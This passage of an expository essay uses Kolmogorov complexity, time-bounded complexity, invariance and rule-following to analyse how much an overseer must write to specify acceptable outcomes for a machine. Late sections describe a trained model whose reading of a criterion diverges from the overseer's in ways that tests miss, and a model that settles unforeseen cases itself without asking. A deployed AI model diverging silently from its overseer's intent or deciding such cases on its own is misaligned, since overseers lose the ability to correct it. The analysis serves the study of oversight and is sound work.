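Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, prove this with a constant as the small term. The constant is the length of a fixed program that reads the two parts and prints *x*. Their proof uses programs that mark their own ends. Without this requirement, the description must also record where the first part stops, which adds length of order log *n*, according to Vereshchagin and Shen's *Algorithmic statistics* (2016).

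There are 2^*n* outcomes, so log₂|A| is *n* − S. Substituting this and rearranging gives

S ≤ K(A) + (*n* − K(*x*)) + a small term

The *regularity* of *x* is *n* − K(*x*), the number of bits that its shortest description saves. The inequality holds for every accepted outcome, so a criterion's selection can exceed K(A) by at most the regularity of the least regular outcome it accepts.

A criterion checks strings rather than listing them, so its length isn't quite K(A). But if the criterion is a program that accepts or rejects every string, a short loop can run it on all 2^*n* strings and print the ones that pass. The loop adds a constant number of bits, and specifying *n* adds about 18 more when *n* is 1,000.

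Suppose a 50-bit criterion narrows the 1,000-bit strings by 900 bits. It accepts 2^100 strings (about 10³⁰), so 100 bits are enough to give any accepted string's position in a list of them. The criterion and the position together describe the string in about 150 bits, and only a tiny minority of 1,000-bit strings have descriptions that short.

A counting argument gives nearly the same limit without using programs. There are fewer than 2^51 texts of 50 bits or less. If each accepts at most 2^100 strings, together they accept fewer than 2^151, or less than one string in 2^849. This holds for any fixed interpreter, even a person.

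Short criteria cannot single out most strings. Like the coin-toss table, a string of 1,000 coin tosses almost certainly has less than 10 bits of regularity. A 50-bit criterion that accepts this string can exert only about 60 selection bits. A criterion that accepts only this string exerts 1,000, so its text needs about 990 bits, which is nearly as long as the string itself.

An overseer can always add a bit of selection by making the criterion about one bit longer. "Begins with these 100 binary digits", followed by the digits, is a little over 100 bits long and exerts 100 bits of selection, and the accepted strings don't need any regularity. Vereshchagin and Shen show that this works for any set that contains *x*. The overseer splits the list of its members into 2^*s* equal parts and gives the number of the part that contains *x*. This makes the criterion about *s* bits longer and adds *s*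 bits of selection.

### Kolmogorov's structure function

In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed a function that captures this trade-off for one outcome at a time. The *structure function* of *x* takes a budget of α bits and returns the log-size of the smallest set that contains *x* and has a description within the budget:

h(α) = the smallest log₂|A| among sets A that contain *x* and have K(A) ≤ α

Subtracting h(α) from *n* gives the most bits of selection that a criterion within that budget can provide while still accepting *x*. The table shows this maximum for four 1,000-digit outcomes, ignoring small overheads.

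| Outcome | Shortest description | Most selection with 50 bits | With 250 bits | With 500 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 zeros | a few bits | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 coin tosses, then 500 zeros | 500 bits | 550 | 750 | 1,000 |
| An "antistochastic" string | 500 bits | 50 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 coin tosses | 1,000 bits | 50 | 250 | 500 |

The antistochastic string has 500 bits of regularity, just like the string that ends in 500 zeros. No 250-bit criterion can exert 750 bits of selection around it, even though the inequality would allow this for a string with that much regularity. Until the budget reaches 500 bits, the overseer does no better than with coin tosses. At 500 bits, the overseer can single out the whole string.

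Vereshchagin and Shen construct antistochastic strings by elimination. Sets with *i*-bit descriptions and 2^*j* members contain at most about 2^(*i*+*j*) strings in total. So you can cross out every string that belongs to a set with a short description and unusually few members, and some strings will be left. The first of these is antistochastic. If you erase all but any 500 of its digits, you can recover the missing ones with very little extra information.

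An outcome must therefore be regular for a short criterion to single it out, but regularity is not sufficient. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that structure functions of every shape occur, within some obvious constraints and up to logarithmic terms. But Vereshchagin and Shen show that a random process with a simple description has a negligible chance of producing a string like the antistochastic one. They regard whether such strings turn up in the real world as a philosophical question. The string that ends in zeros is probably a better guide to ordinary outcomes than the antistochastic one.

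### Patterns that nobody has time to find

The main objection to this argument is that Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. The loop that lists an acceptance set has to go through 2^1,000 strings, which no computer will ever do. A string may therefore have a short description and still look random to everyone who sees it.

About one string in 2^60 meets the criterion "the SHA-256 hash of x begins with 60 zeros". SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into 256 binary digits, which change unpredictably when the text changes. The best known way to find such a string is trial and error, which takes about thirteen days on average at a trillion hashes a second. The resulting string looks random.

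This example doesn't test the inequality, because the sentence takes 336 bits of ASCII and exerts only 60 bits of selection, so the accepted strings don't need any regularity. But suppose the outcomes are strings of a million digits, and the criterion divides each string into 10,000 blocks of 100 digits and requires the hash of every block to begin with 60 zeros. It then exerts about 600,000 bits of selection, far more than the number of bits in its text, even if the text has to include a program for SHA-256.

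Each accepted string now has a description of little more than 400,000 bits. About 2^40 of the possible blocks pass, so 40 bits are enough to give a block's position among them. But to turn a position back into a block, you would have to hash the possible blocks in order and count the ones that pass. This takes 2^99 hashes per block on average, or about 20 billion years at a trillion hashes a second.

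The *time-bounded complexity* K^t(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* within *t* steps. When *t* is small, the shortest such program may have to contain *x* in full, so K^t(*x*) can be close to the length of *x*. As *t* grows, K^t(*x*) falls towards K(*x*). Vereshchagin and Shen point out that Kolmogorov mentioned this definition in his first paper on complexity. He expected that, for some objects, every short program would take unrealistically long to run. He planned another paper on the subject but never published it.

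The hash example assumes that SHA-256 has no shortcut, which nobody has proved. *Optimal probabilistic polynomial time compression and the Slepian-Wolf theorem* (Bauwens, 2018) shows the same phenomenon without such an assumption. A fast randomised algorithm can compress some strings that nobody could decompress even in double-exponential time.

### Does the inequality survive a time limit?

The proof of the inequality describes *x* by its position in a list, but listing a set is typically slow, as Zimand (2011) notes in *On the optimal compression of sets in PSPACE*. We might hope for a description that is just as short but quick to decode, at least when the criterion is quick to check.

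Nobody knows whether such descriptions always exist, and it would be astonishing if they did (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*). Each of the 2^40 blocks that pass the hash test would then have a fast program of about 40 bits that prints it (in Goldberg and colleagues' version, the programs can also use random bits). You could pick programs of that length at random, run each one briefly and hash its output. A reasonable share would print a passing block, so you would need relatively few attempts instead of 2^60. The same method would quickly solve any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and would break most modern cryptography.

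Recognising *x* is easier than producing it. Zimand proves that, for sets whose membership a computer can check with a moderate amount of memory, about log₂|A| bits are enough for a fast program to tell *x* apart from every other member of A. The proof relies on an unproved assumption about how much memory some long computations need. So a short description may still be useful under a time limit if someone else supplies the outcome and the description only has to identify it.

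### Information for an observer with limited time

Anyone who has the hash criterion can hash an accepted string to see that it is unusual. There is no such check for the output of a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string, because no fast test can distinguish that string from coin tosses.

Suppose the criterion for million-digit strings is "this generator produces x from some 128-bit seed". At most 2^128 strings pass, so S is at least 999,872 bits. The generator and a seed give a short description of each accepted string and produce it quickly, so even the string's time-bounded complexity is low. But if the generator is secure, someone who has the string and the criterion but not the seed can't tell the string from a million coin tosses. Finding the short description could mean trying every seed.

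A low K^t therefore doesn't mean that anyone can see the pattern. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a pair of measures that depend on what an observer with limited time can work out. They start from a random source of strings and consider every program that can, within a time limit, generate strings and calculate the probability P(*x*) of generating any given string. They then choose the program that minimises

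the length of the program + the average of log₂(1/P(*x*))

The length of the chosen program is the *epiplexity* of the source, which measures the structure the observer can learn. The average is its *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks like noise. Finzi and colleagues prove that a secure pseudorandom generator has nearly as much time-bounded entropy as coin tosses, and that its epiplexity is close to a small constant. In the example above, the time-bounded entropy would be about a million bits, although the Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits.

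We can apply this to a criterion by picking one of its accepted outcomes at random. The Shannon entropy is then *n* − S, and the time-bounded entropy lies between that and roughly *n*. The difference between the two entropies is the amount of selection that the observer can't detect. It is close to zero for the palindromes and nearly all of the 999,872 bits for the generator.

Finzi and colleagues also experimented with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that repeatedly update by a fixed rule. Each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules, and 8 bits can name any of them. They trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. With rule 15, the models soon predicted the results almost perfectly. With rule 30, they made no progress, so the estimated entropy was high and the estimated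 epiplexity negligible. With rule 54, they kept improving as they trained, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

So rules of the same length can produce results that look trivial, random or richly structured to the same learner. The measurements are rough, though. The two methods of estimating epiplexity often give values that differ severalfold, although they mostly rank data sets similarly. A model's failure to find a pattern also doesn't show that none exists. For example, *The program is still there, and searching for it obeys a conservation law* (Silva, 2026) reports a 74.5-bit program that prints the first 500 digits of rule 30's centre column.

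The objection refutes the claim that short criteria lead to outcomes that look simple, but the overseer still has no more outcomes to choose from. The limit of 2^151 strings came from counting texts, so it holds however long it takes to compute a string from its description. An overseer who uses a hash function or a generator will get strings that look irregular, but can't target a particular one without adding bits to the criterion.

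### Good outcomes without a pattern

A short criterion can accept highly irregular outcomes as long as it leaves the irregular detail open. Vereshchagin and Vitányi give the example of sending a picture of rain over a channel with limited capacity. If nobody cares where the drops fall, the sender can just say that it is a picture of rain, and the receiver can place the drops at random.

The difficulty arises when the irregular part matters. Suppose a council has to decide which of 1,000 houses an inspector should visit, and 100 of them, with no pattern, have damaged drains. "Visit every house" is short, and it works if the council can afford 1,000 visits. If the council can afford only 100, the only good outcome is to visit exactly the houses with damaged drains, and it takes about 464 bits to specify which ones they are. "Visit the houses with damaged drains" is shorter but, like the instruction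 to phone only willing customers, it leaves somebody else to supply the missing bits.

Waste can therefore substitute for length, as long as some good outcome is regular, even if the irregular ones would be better or cheaper.

Sometimes none of the good outcomes is very regular. Suppose that only one in 2^900 of the 1,000-bit outcomes is good, which leaves 2^100 good ones, and that they are scattered at random. The most regular of them probably has about 100 bits of regularity. An adequate criterion can't accept any bad outcome, so it must exert at least 900 bits of selection. By the inequality, it then needs at least about 800 bits of text. Naming the most regular good outcome would take about 900 bits. If a string of 1,000 zeros happened to be good, a criterion of a few bits would be enough.

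An overseer may also fail to notice that a good outcome has a short description, and a fast general method for finding out is unlikely to exist. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) cites a theorem by Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass that *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist if and only if every fast algorithm for computing K^t makes mistakes on a non-negligible share of strings. Silva proves that, if one-way functions exist, there are also families of strings that all have short, fast programs, but any given fast method will almost always fail to find such a program. An overseer faced with one of these strings would have to copy it out in full, even though a much shorter criterion would single it out.

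## What the interpreter of a short criterion supplies

The length of a criterion depends on who or what reads it. "Is a prime number" takes 136 bits of ASCII, which is enough for someone who knows English and arithmetic. John Tromp's page *Binary Lambda Calculus* contains a 167-bit program that prints which numbers are prime, written in a minimal programming language he invented in 2004. An equivalent program in Haskell, a more ordinary language, takes 184 bits and needs a compiler and libraries far larger than itself.

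If a criterion's length could vary without limit from one language to another, it would not measure anything about the criterion. The *invariance theorem* limits this variation, but too loosely to help with a short criterion.

### The invariance theorem

Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each proved the theorem in the 1960s. It concerns universal languages, which can run programs from any other language. If U and V are two of these, there is a constant *c* such that

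|K_U(*x*) − K_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*

for every string *x*, where K_U(*x*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *x* measured in U. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, give a short proof:

1. Number all the programming languages 0, 1, 2 and so on.
2. To run a program *p* from language number *e* in U, write *e* zeros, then a 1, then *p*.
3. U counts the zeros before the first 1, which identifies the language, and then runs *p* by that language's rules.

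So a string with an *n*-bit program in language number *e* has a program of *n* + *e* + 1 bits in U. The extra *e* + 1 bits only name the language, so they are the same for every string. If V can also run programs from other languages by adding a fixed number of bits, then the lengths of a string's shortest programs in U and V differ by at most a constant. The same proof works for criteria if the programs return verdicts instead of printing strings.

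Not every universal language keeps the extra length fixed. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes one in which you write program number *q* as a row of *q* ones. This language can run every program, but a 20-bit program becomes more than a million ones.

Kolmogorov expected that any two reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He was about right for languages designed to be small. Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, wrote interpreters for two minimal languages, one 124 bits long and the other 210. The physicist Roger Penrose's universal Turing machine, which was not designed to be short, takes 5,495 bits.

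Kolmogorov's example was *War and Peace*, and a few hundred bits make no difference to a novel with millions of characters. But the palindrome criterion is only 192 bits long, so a constant of a few hundred bits could double its length or account for nearly all of it.

### A one-bit name for any criterion

The situation is worse for a single criterion. Suppose U is any universal language in which the coin-toss table needs about a million bits. We can define a new language, U′, with two rules. If the text is just 0, apply the coin-toss table. If the text begins with 1, remove the 1 and run the rest in U.

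U′ is still universal, and every text from U works in it with one extra bit. But one bit is now enough to specify the coin-toss table. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) uses the same construction to give any chosen string a very short program.

The invariance theorem still holds for U and U′, but the constant is about a million bits because a translator from U′ to U has to contain the coin-toss table. The counting argument also holds, since only one criterion can have the text 0. Both results are about what a language can do for many criteria at once, so neither prevents someone from designing a language that gives one chosen criterion a short text.

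Ruling out U′ as contrived and insisting on the simplest language leads to a regress, as *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity* (2020) points out. We would first need a measure of simplicity for languages, and then a way to choose that measure.

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in *Solomonoff prediction*, a method of forecasting that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a row of zeros and asks what comes next. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a "gruesome" language it is the other way round, and a forecaster who used that language could expect a one. (The name comes from Nelson Goodman's word "grue", for things that are green if already observed and blue otherwise.)

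Defenders of the method reply that forecasters with different languages come to agree as they see more data. Neth accepts this for the ideal method, which no computer can carry out, but shows that the approximations a computer could use don't always converge. Even with the ideal method, eventual agreement is little help to an overseer who issues one short text and needs it to work the first time.

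### What the text leaves to the interpreter

In U′ the million bits are in the interpreter instead of the text. We can make this exact with conditional complexity, K(*x* given *y*), the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when the computer already has *y*.

Anyone who has the interpreter and the text can work out the verdicts by running one on the other. So, up to small terms,

K(verdicts given interpreter) ≤ L

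Bédard also proves a *chain rule*, by which you can describe two things together by describing one of them and then the other with the first one's help. The order makes no difference to the total, again up to small terms:

K(interpreter) + K(verdicts given interpreter) = K(verdicts) + K(interpreter given verdicts)

Combining the two gives

K(verdicts) ≤ L + [K(interpreter) − K(interpreter given verdicts)]

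The part in square brackets is the information the interpreter shares with the criterion. It measures how much easier the interpreter would be to describe if you already had the verdicts. Together, the text and this shared information must account for the whole complexity of the verdicts.

For the coin-toss table, the left side is about 1,048,576 bits. An overseer who lists every verdict puts all of those bits in the text, while one who uses the one-bit name leaves nearly all of them in the interpreter. If a library already held half the table, the overseer would have to send the other half.

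A criterion can be shortened without moving any information into the interpreter. Cutting the palindrome criterion from 680 bits to 192, for example, only removed padding. But if the verdicts are complex and the text is short, the interpreter must contain the information that the text lacks.

### Who pays for the interpreter?

An *inclusive count* measures both the text of the specification and its interpreter. The argument for this is that anyone who relies on the criterion has to trust both, since a mistake in either can change the acceptance set. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) applies this standard to file compression, where a fair comparison includes the instructions for decompressing the file. Otherwise, you could "compress" any film to one bit by storing the film in the decompressor.

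A *message count* includes only what the overseer sends. Its defenders can say that the length of a letter doesn't include the English language either. They can add that the interpreter already exists, that the overseer shares it with everyone else, and that it serves many criteria. If an interpreter of ten million bits serves 100,000 criteria, each one's share is only 100 bits.

The inclusive count gives nearly all criteria in English about the same size, because the reader's knowledge of English is so much larger than any of the texts. It is therefore useless for deciding which of two criteria is harder to write. The message count does not solve the problem posed by U′.

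### The remote control with one button

Suppose a kitchen machine has a remote control with one button. When the owner presses it, the machine cooks lentil soup from a built-in 10,000-bit recipe.

By the message count, the owner has sent at most 1 bit, because they can only press or not press. This is the right figure for the owner's variety, since a better soup recipe wouldn't let them order an omelette, just as better machinery didn't give the lift passenger more floors.

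The inclusive count comes to more than 10,000 bits. It is a fair measure of how much has to be right for dinner to be edible, but it would be a silly measure of the owner's control. If the recipe has salt where it should have sugar, the owner will get a bad dinner even if they press the button correctly.

So the two counts answer different questions, and the message count is the one that matters for Ashby's law.

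### A dictionary written after the wish

Suppose an overseer wants a machine to follow the coin-toss table. The overseer writes a dictionary in which "zog" means "accepted by this table", installs it in the machine and sends the message "zog". The message is 24 bits long in ASCII.

The overseer used far more than 24 bits to specify the table, because the dictionary was part of the message and installing it took a million bits. The message count therefore has to include any change that somebody makes to the interpreter because of the wish. This correction removes the problem with U′, since whoever built U′ had to put the table in.

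Suppose instead that the dictionary came first, and that someone who knew nothing of the wish wrote its 2²⁰ entries. There are 2^1,048,576 possible tables, so a table made by tossing coins has at most a one in 2^1,048,556 chance of being among the entries. The overseer would almost certainly find no word for it.

Real languages are somewhere in between. Mathematicians gave prime numbers a short name for their own use, because they often wanted to talk about them. (The Riemann hypothesis has a short formal statement for a similar reason, because a library already defines the terms.) Earlier speakers wanted many of the things we want, so we tend to be able to express our wishes well in their vocabulary. In Ashby's terms, this is supplementation, and the overseer gets it without extra work. It is least reliable for wishes that nobody had before.

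### "Do no harm"

"Do no harm" takes ten characters, or 80 bits of ASCII, and doesn't specify what counts as harm. A human reader has to know already that a surgeon who removes an appendix has done no harm in the relevant sense, although the patient has a wound, and that a friend who reveals a secret may have done a great deal of harm.

A reader who had mastered English grammar but had no human concepts, and who understood "harm" only as damage to tissue, would read the same text as forbidding the operation and allowing the betrayal. To get the verdicts they want, the overseer would have to add an explanation of harm, and nobody knows how long it would be. A page of examples might be enough if the reader's other concepts were close to ours, but otherwise the overseer might have to describe a good part of human psychology.

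The inclusive count includes the concept of harm whichever reader gets the text. The message count is 80 bits for the human reader and possibly millions for the other reader. I think the message count is more useful here as well, because it measures how much the overseer has to write. But it is correct only if the overseer knows which kind of reader they have. An overseer who wrongly assumes that the reader shares their concepts will stop after 80 bits, thinking the specification is complete.

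### Rules that don't apply themselves

So far we have treated the interpreter as a program that could itself be written down. But that program is also a text, so however much of it we write down, something else has to interpret it. Tromp's universal machine is only 232 bits long, but those bits are in binary lambda calculus, so they do nothing unless some device already runs that language.

Ludwig Wittgenstein made this point about rules in general. In *Philosophical Investigations*, he worried that no rule could determine what to do, because "every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule" (reproduced in a University of Notre Dame handout, 2009).

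Saul Kripke turned the worry into an example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they had always meant *quaddition*, which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so they should have answered 5.

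The suggestion is mad, but it is hard to say what makes it false, because every sum the person has ever done fits both functions. Citing a general instruction they learned at school does not rule it out, since the sceptic can find a deviant reading of the instruction too. The invariance theorem does not answer the sceptic, because it assumes that each language already has a definite interpreter.

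One reply is that people mean whatever function they are disposed to compute. Kripke objected that nobody has any disposition to add numbers too large to take in, so the sceptic can redefine quaddition to differ from addition only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass is disposed to break on a distant star even though it will never get there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass on the star would be the same sort of glass, while a person who could handle such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe.

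This dispute hardly matters for twenty-digit strings, because a patient interpreter could give a verdict on every one. Kripke's objection about mistakes matters more. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If they mean whatever they are disposed to compute, 28 is the correct answer. Likewise, if a criterion means whatever its interpreter does with it, the interpreter can never be wrong, so an overseer has no grounds to complain about any verdict.

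To say that an interpreter has made a mistake, we need some other standard. Kripke's proposal, on Wittgenstein's behalf, relies on the community. We say that someone means addition when their answers agree with ours often enough and aren't bizarre when they differ. Philosophers still disagree about whether this solves the puzzle. Whether or not it does, an overseer can accept the more modest point that a text needs a reader who goes on in the same way as the writer would.

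### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gives a more everyday example of the problem in his chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart calls this feature of rules *open texture*. Rules of interpretation reduce the uncertainty but can't remove it, because they also use general words that need interpreting.

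Even the clear cases may depend on more than the words. In his reply to Hart, extracted in Harvard's *legal theory*, Lon Fuller asks about patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park. The truck works perfectly, so it is a vehicle by the dictionary definition, but most readers would hesitate to say that the rule bans it, because they have some idea of what the rule is for.

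Hart attributes open texture partly to our not knowing what will happen and partly to our not having decided what we want. He says that if the world had a finite number of features and we knew every way they could combine, we could settle every case in advance. The twenty-digit strings are such a world, so an overseer with enough paper can list every verdict. The council could not foresee every case that might arise in the park, and when it banned vehicles, it had never weighed the quiet of the park against the pleasure of children in toy cars.

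This is a problem for the accounting of text and interpreter, because the inequality assumes that a complete set of verdicts already exists for them to convey. There was no verdict on the toy car, in the text or in the council's mind, until somebody made a choice, so a longer text couldn't have conveyed one.

This affects some rules much less than others. Hart observes that a rule against killing works well because very few circumstances change how we judge a killing, and we can list most of the exceptions. By contrast, negligence law requires "due care", and courts decide what that means in each case. "Do no harm" is as short as the rule against killing but works much more like "due care", so whoever applies it has a lot to decide, and two conscientious judges may well apply it differently.

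### When the interpreter is learned

Suppose the interpreter is a trained model. Much of what it knows comes from text that people wrote for other purposes, and the message count does not include that knowledge. If the overseer also trains the model on 10,000 of their own yes/no verdicts, those verdicts are part of the message and add at most 10,000 bits to it.

The main argument for the message count was that the overseer and the reader share the interpreter, but they may not share a learned one. The same text may then pick out one acceptance set under the overseer's interpretation and a different one under the model's. The two sets can agree on every case checked and still differ elsewhere, just as addition and quaddition agree on small numbers but differ on larger ones. If an overseer checks a million of the 1,048,576 strings and finds no disagreement, there are still 2^48,576 ways to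 classify the rest.

Models often extend a pattern as people would, so that figure doesn't show that the model is likely to go wrong, just as the huge number of possible functions didn't show that a network couldn't learn addition. But when a criterion is demanding, even a tiny error rate can mean that most of what the model accepts is wrong. Take strings of 1,000 binary digits, of which 2^500 are palindromes. Suppose a model accepts all the palindromes, but also wrongly accepts one in 2^400 of the other strings. No feasible test on random strings would be likely to catch this. Yet the model accepts about 2^600 bad strings, or 2^100 for every palindrome, so a machine that picked an accepted string at random would almost never produce a palindrome.

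Testing the strings that the machine produces would expose this fault at once, because anyone can see that they aren't palindromes. The fault is much harder to detect when people can't easily judge the outcomes. Kripke's appeal to the community doesn't help in those cases, because it requires other people who know the answer.

The model may also meet cases like the toy car, on which the overseer has no settled view. If it decides anyway, it makes a choice that Hart would leave to an official. It could ask the overseer instead, and each answer would lengthen the overseer's message. But it will ask only if it recognises that the case is unfamiliar, and it may not. Someone who had always meant quaddition by "+" would see nothing odd about 68 + 57 and would answer 5 without asking.

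## The work of applying a criterion correctly

A reader may agree with an overseer on what a criterion means and still be unable to tell whether something meets it. "Contains an even number of 1s" and "is a program that eventually halts" are both short and clear. A child can check any string against the first, but nobody has a method for checking every program against the second.

The remaining candidate for measuring a criterion's variety is its *application effort*, the time, computation and evidence it takes to reach the correct verdict on an outcome. Unlike length, which depends only on the criterion's text, effort varies from one outcome to the next, and it can be small for passes and enormous for fails.

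### From parity to halting

The five criteria in this table have between 27 and 34 characters each.

| An outcome passes if it… | Characters | Work to confirm a pass | Work to confirm a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains an even number of 1s | 29 | look at each digit once | the same |
| is a correctly completed Sudoku | 31 | check 27 groups of nine cells | check until one group has a repeat |
| contains 300 mutual friends | 27 | check 44,850 pairs, once someone names the 300 | no known method much faster than trying every group |
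| is a true quantified formula | 28 | no known method that is always fast | the same |
| is a program that eventually halts | 34 | run it until it stops | no general method exists |

For the first criterion, you only have to remember whether the count so far is odd or even, so a string twice as long takes twice the work.

*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses Sudoku as its example of problems that are slow to solve and quick to check. An overseer can tolerate this kind of difficulty, because the machine solves the puzzle and the overseer only has to check the completed grid.

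The third criterion applies to whole social networks. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines a Meta employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. If someone names such a group, a computer can check every pair in it almost instantly. If no such group exists, there is nothing comparable to check, and nobody knows a way to confirm its absence that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

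The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. It is still open, but most computer scientists think the answer is no. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, was 96% confident of this, just after Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved an algebraic version of the conjecture.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted a related belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst-case time needed to solve a standard puzzle called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The paper gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than that. OpenAI published its own refutation in the same month. OpenAI's algorithm, at least, doesn't help anyone who has a puzzle to solve today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it still tries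 every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables or clauses, which is far too many for any computer to store. Fortnow also makes the opposite point, that good practical methods could exist for the cases people care about even if P and NP differ. So a criterion's worst case is only a rough guide to the effort an overseer will face.

Quantified formulas combine "for every" with "there is". Ashby's table game gives a small example, since R can always win if, for every move by D, there is a reply that produces *a*. In the three-by-three table, you can confirm this by looking at no more than nine letters. Suppose instead that the game lasts twenty rounds and each player has two possible moves per round. There are then 2^40 ways to play it, about a trillion. Someone who says that R can always win could hand over R's complete plan, but the plan needs a reply to every sequence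 of moves D might have made so far, which comes to 2,097,150 entries. With a hundred rounds it would have more than 10³⁰. (An overseer who can question a powerful but untrusted machine may get by with far less work, through what theorists call an interactive proof.)

No amount of work is enough to apply the last criterion correctly in every case. Suppose a program could tell whether any given program halts. You could then write a second program that runs the first one on the second program's own code and does the opposite of the result, running forever if the result is "halts" and halting if the result is "runs forever". Either result would be wrong, so the first program can't exist.

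The obstacle here is running time, not a shortage of information. There are 2,097,151 programs of up to 20 bits. If you knew how many of them halt, you could run them all side by side, wait until that many had stopped, and conclude that the rest never will. That number takes 21 bits to write down, so 21 bits are enough to determine which of the two million programs halt. But you would have to wait as long as the slowest program that does halt. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) calls the longest finite running time of any program of up to *n* bits the *busy beaver function*, which grows faster than any function a computer could evaluate.

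An overseer can avoid the problem by using a narrower criterion that is easier to check. "Halts within a million steps" takes at most a million steps to check. "Comes with a formal proof that it halts" is easy to check if the proof is of reasonable length. Both criteria reject some programs that halt, but an adequate criterion can reject good outcomes as long as it accepts at least one.

### Putting length and time together

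Two measures from the theory of computation account for both length and time. They apply to strings, so to use them on a criterion we can write its verdicts as a string of yeses and noes.

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed *logical depth* because he wanted to distinguish a system that could behave in a complex way from one in which complex behaviour has already happened. His first idea was to measure how long the shortest program for a string takes to run. The trouble is that a program a few bits longer may be enormously faster. Vereshchagin and Shen trace how he revised the definition, first by allowing programs slightly longer than the shortest and then by setting a limit on how compressible the program itself may be. In the version he settled on, roughly,

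depth of *x* = the least time in which a program that can be compressed by at most *b* bits prints *x*

A long row of 1s is shallow, because a short program prints it immediately. A string of coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program simply contains the string. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) points out that the digits of pi are less shallow, because a short program can produce them but has to do some computation.

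The coin-toss table of verdicts is therefore shallow. It takes about a million bits to write down, but reaching a verdict then requires looking up only one entry. The table of which 20-bit programs halt has a tiny description, but it takes unimaginably long to compute the table from it. The halting table is therefore easier to write as a criterion but much harder to apply.

Logical depth is very sensitive to the choice of *b*, though. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) constructs a sequence of strings whose depth rises faster than any computable function for suitable values of *b*. Adding 1 to each of those values makes the depth computable. Because allowing one more bit can change the measure this much, it is an unreliable basis for comparing two specifications.

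Depth is also still a time, with length only in the small print. Leonid Levin's measure puts both on one scale, in bits:

Kt(*x*) = the smallest value of (length of *p* + log₂ *t*), over programs *p* that print *x* in *t* steps

Each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the score. The logarithm comes from a method of search. Levin recalls noticing that constructions similar to Kolmogorov and Solomonoff's universal programs give a search algorithm that no other can beat by more than a constant factor. One version runs all programs side by side and gives a program of ℓ bits a share 2^(−ℓ) of the time. A program that needs *t* steps then finishes after about 2^ℓ × *t* steps in total, and the logarithm of that is ℓ + log₂ *t*. A 30-bit program that runs for 2^20 steps scores 50, so the search reaches its output after about 2^50 steps, which takes thirteen days at a billion steps a second.

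This exchange rate is sensible for someone who has to search for the program, but not for an overseer who already has the criterion and has to apply it. Suppose we score how demanding a criterion is by adding the length of its text to the logarithm of the steps per verdict. The 680-bit wording of the palindrome criterion scores about 683. A 192-bit criterion that took 2^99 steps to apply, as many as the 20 billion years of hashing in the earlier example, would be impossible to use, yet it would score only 291, less than half as much.

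### What a few false accepts cost

When applying a criterion correctly takes too long, people and machines take shortcuts and make mistakes. The damage from accepting bad outcomes is easy to calculate.

Let *p* be the share of outcomes that are good, so that a perfectly applied criterion has selection bits S = log₂(1/*p*). Let *f* be the false-accept rate, the probability that the checker accepts a bad outcome. Bayes' rule gives

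P(good given accepted) / P(good) = P(accepted given good) / P(accepted)

The left side is the factor by which acceptance raises the chance that an outcome is good. The base-2 logarithm of this factor is the *effective selection*. A perfect checker accepts only the good outcomes, so the factor is 1/*p* and the effective selection is S.

Now suppose the checker makes false accepts but never rejects a good outcome. Then P(accepted given good) is 1, and

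P(accepted) = *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*

which is at least *f*. The factor is therefore at most 1/*f*. If the checker also rejects some good outcomes, the factor is smaller still. So

effective selection ≤ log₂(1/*f*)

Suppose exactly one of the 1,048,576 twenty-digit binary strings is good, and the checker wrongly accepts one bad string in a thousand. About 1,050 strings then pass, including the good one. Applied correctly, the criterion would exert 20 bits of selection, but with this checker it exerts about 10.

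| False-accept rate | Effective selection | Share of accepted strings that are good |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 20 bits | 100% |
| one in a billion | 19.998 bits | 99.9% |
| one in a million | 19.0 bits | 49% |
| one in a thousand | 9.96 bits | 0.1% |
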